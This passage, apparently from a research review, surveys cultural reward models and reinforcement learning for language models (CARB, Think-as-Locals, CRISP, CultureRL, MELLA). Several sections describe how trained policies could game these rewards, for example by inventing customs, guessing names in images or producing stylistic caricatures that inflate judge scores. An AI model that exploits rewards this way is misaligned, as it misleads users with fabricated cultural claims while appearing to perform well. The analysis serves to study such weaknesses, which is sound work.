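The models were worst at judging localized factuality. On a scale of 0 to 100 that averages performance over the five possible grades, Qwen3-4B scored 22.5 on localized factuality before training and between 32 and 43 on the other three qualities. Reinforcement learning raised the factuality score by at most 0.6 points. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore left localized factuality out when they used their trained judge as a reward.

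Whitehouse and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 3,000 prompts. The judge compared the policy's eight answers to each prompt in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average score. In ten languages, human raters preferred the trained policy's answer 55.7% of the time and the untrained model's 35.2%. The average human rating rose from 3.31 for the untrained model to 3.67 out of 5 for the trained policy. The average rating from a separate automatic judge rose from 3.36 to 4.22, more than twice as much. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automatic judges give higher ratings to "a stylistic caricature" of native writing.

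The test prompts left out localized factuality too, so the results don't show whether the trained policy made more or fewer false statements about local life.

### Surface cues in cultural reward models

Reward models have biases about length and confidence, and they can also respond to superficial signs of culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark to measure this. It covers ten cultures and four domains: commonsense knowledge, values, safety and language (including idioms). A reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models wrote the wrong answers using reference material that didn't match the question.

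The best reward model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to act as a judge, chose correctly 76.5% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest. CARB scores also predicted how well the reward models worked in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tests, compared with less than 10% for scores on a general benchmark translated into other languages.

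To find out what the reward models were responding to, the team changed answers to commonsense questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture in four ways:

- replacing the central cultural concept but keeping the explicit mention of the culture
- removing the explicit mention of the culture
- translating the answer into another language
- rephrasing the sentences

Only the first change should affect the score much, and it had the largest effect for three of the ten reward models tested. The other seven, which also had lower CARB scores, were more sensitive to the superficial changes. Such a model might barely lower the score if a policy replaced a real custom with an invented one, as long as the answer still named the right country.

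#### Training the judge to think like a local

The team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write out criteria from the local point of view before it compares two answers. The reward for the judge has two parts. It gets +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 for choosing the wrong one. It also gets a score for how much its criteria help:

criteria reward = log p(right verdict, given the criteria) − log p(right verdict, without them)

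The program averages this over the tokens of the verdict. If the criteria raise the probability of a one-token verdict from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.59.

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing method for training reasoning judges reached 75.5% when Zhang and colleagues retrained it in a comparable setup, so the new method may account for only about three points of the gain, and the rest may come from the training data or from reasoning in general. The trained judges did respond more to the cultural concept and less to surface features.

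The reward doesn't depend on whether the criteria are true, so a judge that invents a custom still receives the full criteria reward if the custom favors the right answer. The main results also measure the judge's accuracy rather than the output of a policy trained with it.

### CRISP: rewarding appropriate behavior

CRISP applies a cultural reward to the policy itself. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and used GPT-5.5 to turn them into social situations that don't state the norm. Other copies of the model checked that each situation contained enough clues to infer the norm without revealing it. This left 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures, and 222 of those questions became a test set called NormCompass.

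GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers from many models on a scale of 1 to 5, using the norm as a reference. Pairs of answers with different ratings were used to train a four-billion-parameter reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. On 100 answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The CRISP reward model was better than general reward models at choosing among existing answers. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark that checks each answer against three norms, picking one of 16 answers at random scored 56.9. Picking with the CRISP reward model scored 60.2, while all seven general reward models scored slightly below random choice.

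One reason may be that general reward models give high scores to polite answers even when they are inappropriate. For each of 71 situations, Yuan and colleagues compared an appropriate answer with a vague one and with one that was equally polite but broke the norm. General reward models often scored the appropriate answer above the vague one, but they scored it above the polite, wrong one much less reliably. For the German farewell, they gave a higher score to the advice to open the gift later in private. The CRISP model may have had an advantage because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and filtered these answers and also labelled the training data.

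#### Adding a reward for recognizing the norm

During GRPO, the policy writes an answer and a short explanation. The cultural reward model sees only the answer. Its raw score r has no fixed range, so the team converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

cultural reward = σ( (r + 2.08) / 6.89 )

The constants come from the median and spread of scores on a validation set, where the middle half of the answers would get between 0.31 and 0.64.

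A second model, which the team calls the Norm Grounding Supervisor, reads the answer, the explanation and the reference norm. It estimates the probability that the response is grounded in that norm. The total is:

reward = cultural reward + λ × probability of grounding

"Grounding" here means recognizing the relevant norm, not having evidence for the claims in the answer.

Suppose that, among four answers to the question about the gift, advice to open it gets a cultural reward of 0.64 and advice to wait gets 0.31. Suppose also that the probability of grounding is 0.9 for an explanation that names the custom and 0.1 for one that doesn't, and that λ is 0.2. The advantages below use CRISP's version of the standard deviation, which divides by three for a group of four.

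| Answer | Reward | Advantage without the norm term | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open it, names the custom | 0.82 | +0.87 | +1.16 |
| Open it, doesn't name the custom | 0.66 | +0.87 | +0.40 |
| Wait, names the custom | 0.49 | −0.87 | −0.40 |
| Wait, doesn't name the custom | 0.33 | −0.87 | −1.16 |

The norm term favors answers that recommend the right behavior for the right reason. At this value of λ, the reward for naming the custom is too small to make up for recommending the wrong behavior.

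#### Results with and without the norm term

Yuan and colleagues trained three policies. Each cell shows the score before training, after training with the cultural reward alone, and after training with both terms. CulShield is a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge.

| Policy | NormCompass (out of 5) | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 → 3.69 → 3.86 | 56.2 → 57.6 → 60.3 | 73.1 → 80.2 → 77.9 |
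| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 → 3.95 → 4.01 | 60.1 → 60.1 → 58.8 | 69.6 → 74.1 → 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 → 3.02 → 3.09 | 39.9 → 51.8 → 53.7 | 55.8 → 60.5 → 57.2 |

The cultural reward alone improved eight of the nine scores and barely changed the ninth. Adding the norm term raised every policy's NormCompass score, but only by 0.06 to 0.17. It also raised the CultureForest scores of two of the three policies. The third, Qwen3-8B, scored lower mainly because more of its answers were in the wrong format. Among its valid answers, the score rose from 60.9 to 61.2.

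On CulShield, the norm term lowered two of the three scores by two to three points even among valid answers, so formatting doesn't explain the drop. All the trained policies still scored higher than their starting points, but rewarding a policy for recognizing norms in its explanations didn't reliably improve its knowledge of them.

Training Qwen3-4B with a general Skywork reward model of the same size raised its NormCompass score to 3.52 but cut its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0. CultureForest is stronger evidence for CRISP than NormCompass is, because GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training data for CRISP's reward model and graded NormCompass.

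The norm term seems to have protected what the policies already did well. In situations where a policy had clearly recognized the norm before training, the cultural reward alone made its answers worse. Adding the norm term reduced this decline.

### CultureRL: a survey majority as the norm

CRISP rewards a suitable action in a particular situation, while *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement with a country's prevailing opinions. The team used the World Values Survey, an international poll, and chose 62 questions on which countries clearly differed. They treated each country's most common answer to a question as its norm, such as "family is very important in my life" for Iraq. They sorted the questions into eight topics, such as religion and work ethics.

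During training, a program finds the topic closest to the prompt and retrieves the country's norms for it. GPT-4o-mini then compares the policy's answer with those norms:

- +1 if the answer supports at least one norm and contradicts none
- 0 if it is unrelated or evasive
- −1 if it contradicts any of them

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 500 questions for each of nine countries. For the single model covering all nine countries, the average match with their survey responses rose from 72.5 to 82.8 out of 100, while supervised fine-tuning reached 79.5. The same survey supplied both the norms and this test. On a different survey of values, the average distance from the published national scores fell from 246 to 118, while supervised fine-tuning reached 135.

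The reward is less reliable than these results suggest. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with 81% of the labels the team gave 101 answers by hand. All 101 answers concerned Chinese norms, so the check doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o-mini judges answers about Iraqi or Turkish norms.

Rewarding the most common answer also hides disagreement within a country. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement, and the model also agrees 60% of the time before this training. If agreement earns +1 and disagreement earns −1, the best policy under a KL penalty would agree 92% of the time with β at 1, and practically always with β at 0.1.

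In one published example, a user asked whether someone who had cut off their family should still pay for an elderly relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi version of the model said it would pay, because in "Iraqi cultural values, family is very important". A supervised model listed considerations on both sides. Zhao and colleagues prefer the decisive answer because it follows the dominant value. That makes sense for a model meant to imitate a typical respondent, but a historian would usually want to know who disagreed.

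CRISP and CultureRL used different models and tests, so their results don't show which reward is better. CRISP's reward is more sensitive to circumstances because the norm has to fit a specific situation. The origin of the norms is clearer in CultureRL because each one comes from a recorded majority.

### Looking up cultural facts

A model can also look up cultural information when it answers, without any reward training. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested two ways to do this. One retrieved passages from a knowledge base that the team compiled from four cultural datasets. The other used Google search and was available only for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

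Search improved Gemini's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social norms. Without search, the model picked Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, but with search it correctly picked "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2% with search, compared with 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base.

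The knowledge base helped some models on some tests, but it often returned a passage that matched only the country or only the situation. Its coverage was also uneven. About a fifth to a quarter of the entries in two of its sources were about the United States.

A test of stereotypes asked for a person's nationality based only on a trait, such as being "a fighter". The right response was to say that the model was unsure, but Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. A grounding reward that checks claims against the web could have the same effect, because pages that repeat a stereotype would appear to support it.

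Neither method helped measurably with open-ended writing. Nine people from each of ten countries rated how culturally informed the models' stories were, and the differences between the methods were no larger than chance would produce. Some stories written with the methods named more local dishes and games. But search sometimes made Gemini summarize a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from writing like someone who has lived in it. They tested only small models of the time in English.

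### Fluent descriptions that leave out the important name

A fluent image description can have little cultural content. Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MELLA*, using a photograph of Prince Abdullah bin Bandar, a Saudi royal. A model trained for fluent Arabic described a man in traditional clothing and explained his headdress, but didn't identify him. A model that had also learned from Arabic websites named him.

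The team trained models in eight languages, including Arabic, Czech and Korean, on two kinds of text: detailed English descriptions translated into each language, and the short captions that local websites attach to their own images. The team measured cultural content with a program that counted how many keywords from the local caption appeared in the model's description. It used METEOR, a score for overlap with a reference text, as a rough check on fluency. The table shows results for InternVL2-8B.

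| Training text | Czech keywords | Czech METEOR | Korean keywords | Korean METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated descriptions | 1.8% | 15.6 | 0.7% | 29.4 |
| Local captions | 17.7% | 0.6 | 6.9% | 1.0 |
| Both together | 15.6% | 12.2 | 5.1% | 22.8 |

Fluency and cultural content came from different data, and training on both kept most of the fluency and most of the cultural content. The pattern was weaker for Qwen2-VL-7B, which found fewer Czech keywords after training on local captions alone than after training on translations. In seven languages, volunteers preferred the InternVL2 model trained on both kinds of text, but in Russian they preferred the model without this training by 69% to 16%.

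Leaving out a name is an omission rather than a fabrication, although Gao, Fei and colleagues call the missing names "cultural hallucination". "A man in traditional clothing" has perfect factual precision. Their training was supervised and used no reward. If a developer used their keyword score as a reward, it would have the same weakness as the keyword reward of the intangible-heritage model. The policy would do best by guessing who was in every picture, because the reward would not penalize wrong names.

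### From appropriate answers to factual writing

None of these studies counted fabricated claims in the models' outputs. NormCompass, CultureForest and CultureRL's surveys measure suitable behavior or opinions, and MENLO's reward measures language, so a model could score well on them however often it fabricates claims.

The tests of cultural knowledge are more relevant to factual grounding. CRISP's cultural reward improved CulShield scores for all three policies, and search improved Gemini's answers about Ethiopia. But picking the right option from a list is easier than writing a paragraph without inventing anything. The CARB experiment that replaced cultural concepts also shows that some reward models would not detect when one custom is substituted for another.

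CRISP offers some protection by instructing GPT-5.6 Sol to ignore cultural vocabulary and judge only the practical outcome, so the model's labels don't favor answers with a lot of exotic detail. But the labels don't penalize false detail either. The answer with the invented German law could score high on both parts of the reward, because it recommends the right behavior and its explanation could still name the right custom.

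The norm term may also encourage guessing, much as Kang and colleagues' penalty for abstaining did. With λ at 0.2, a correct guess about the custom can add as much as 0.2 to the reward, while a wrong guess or an admission of not knowing adds almost nothing. A history model would need a separate penalty for unsupported claims about customs, or credit for saying the custom is unknown.

### Who decides what the norm is

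Someone has to write down a norm before a model can be rewarded for following it. CultureRL takes its norms from the majority of a survey sample. In CRISP, more than half of the norms came from quiz questions, which a DeepSeek model converted into general statements. Some of CARB's prompts came from a collection of cultural assertions generated by GPT-3.5. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024), which introduced this collection, acknowledges that nobody can trace such assertions to their sources and that people could use them to reinforce stereotypes.

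Language models can make assertions about a culture without stereotyping it. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two native speakers assessed 30 model-generated assertions about weddings and death in Egypt, China, Indonesia and Japan. For most of the countries and languages, they judged the majority free of stereotypes and overgeneralization. The check was small, and a minority of stereotyped norms could still harm training, because a reward applies the same norm to thousands of answers.

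A reward can also turn a reasonable norm into a stereotype. If a policy gets a higher reward for naming a norm clearly, it may learn to replace "Many people in Germany open a gift at once", which describes a tendency, with "Germans open gifts at once". Yuan and colleagues warn against using their data or reward models to make assumptions about individuals based on their cultural identity.

Rewards based on recent cultural data can also be unreliable for historical writing. The World Values Survey responses in CultureRL's main test date from 2017 to 2020, and CRISP's norms describe present-day etiquette. Neither shows how an Iraqi family in 1920 treated its elderly relatives, yet a reward based on them would favor a text that attributed modern attitudes to that family. One safeguard is to treat a statement about a custom like any other factual claim and require evidence for the place, group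 and period. The survey could then support "most Iraqis who took part in a recent survey said that adult children should care for their parents", but not "Iraqis have always cared for their parents".
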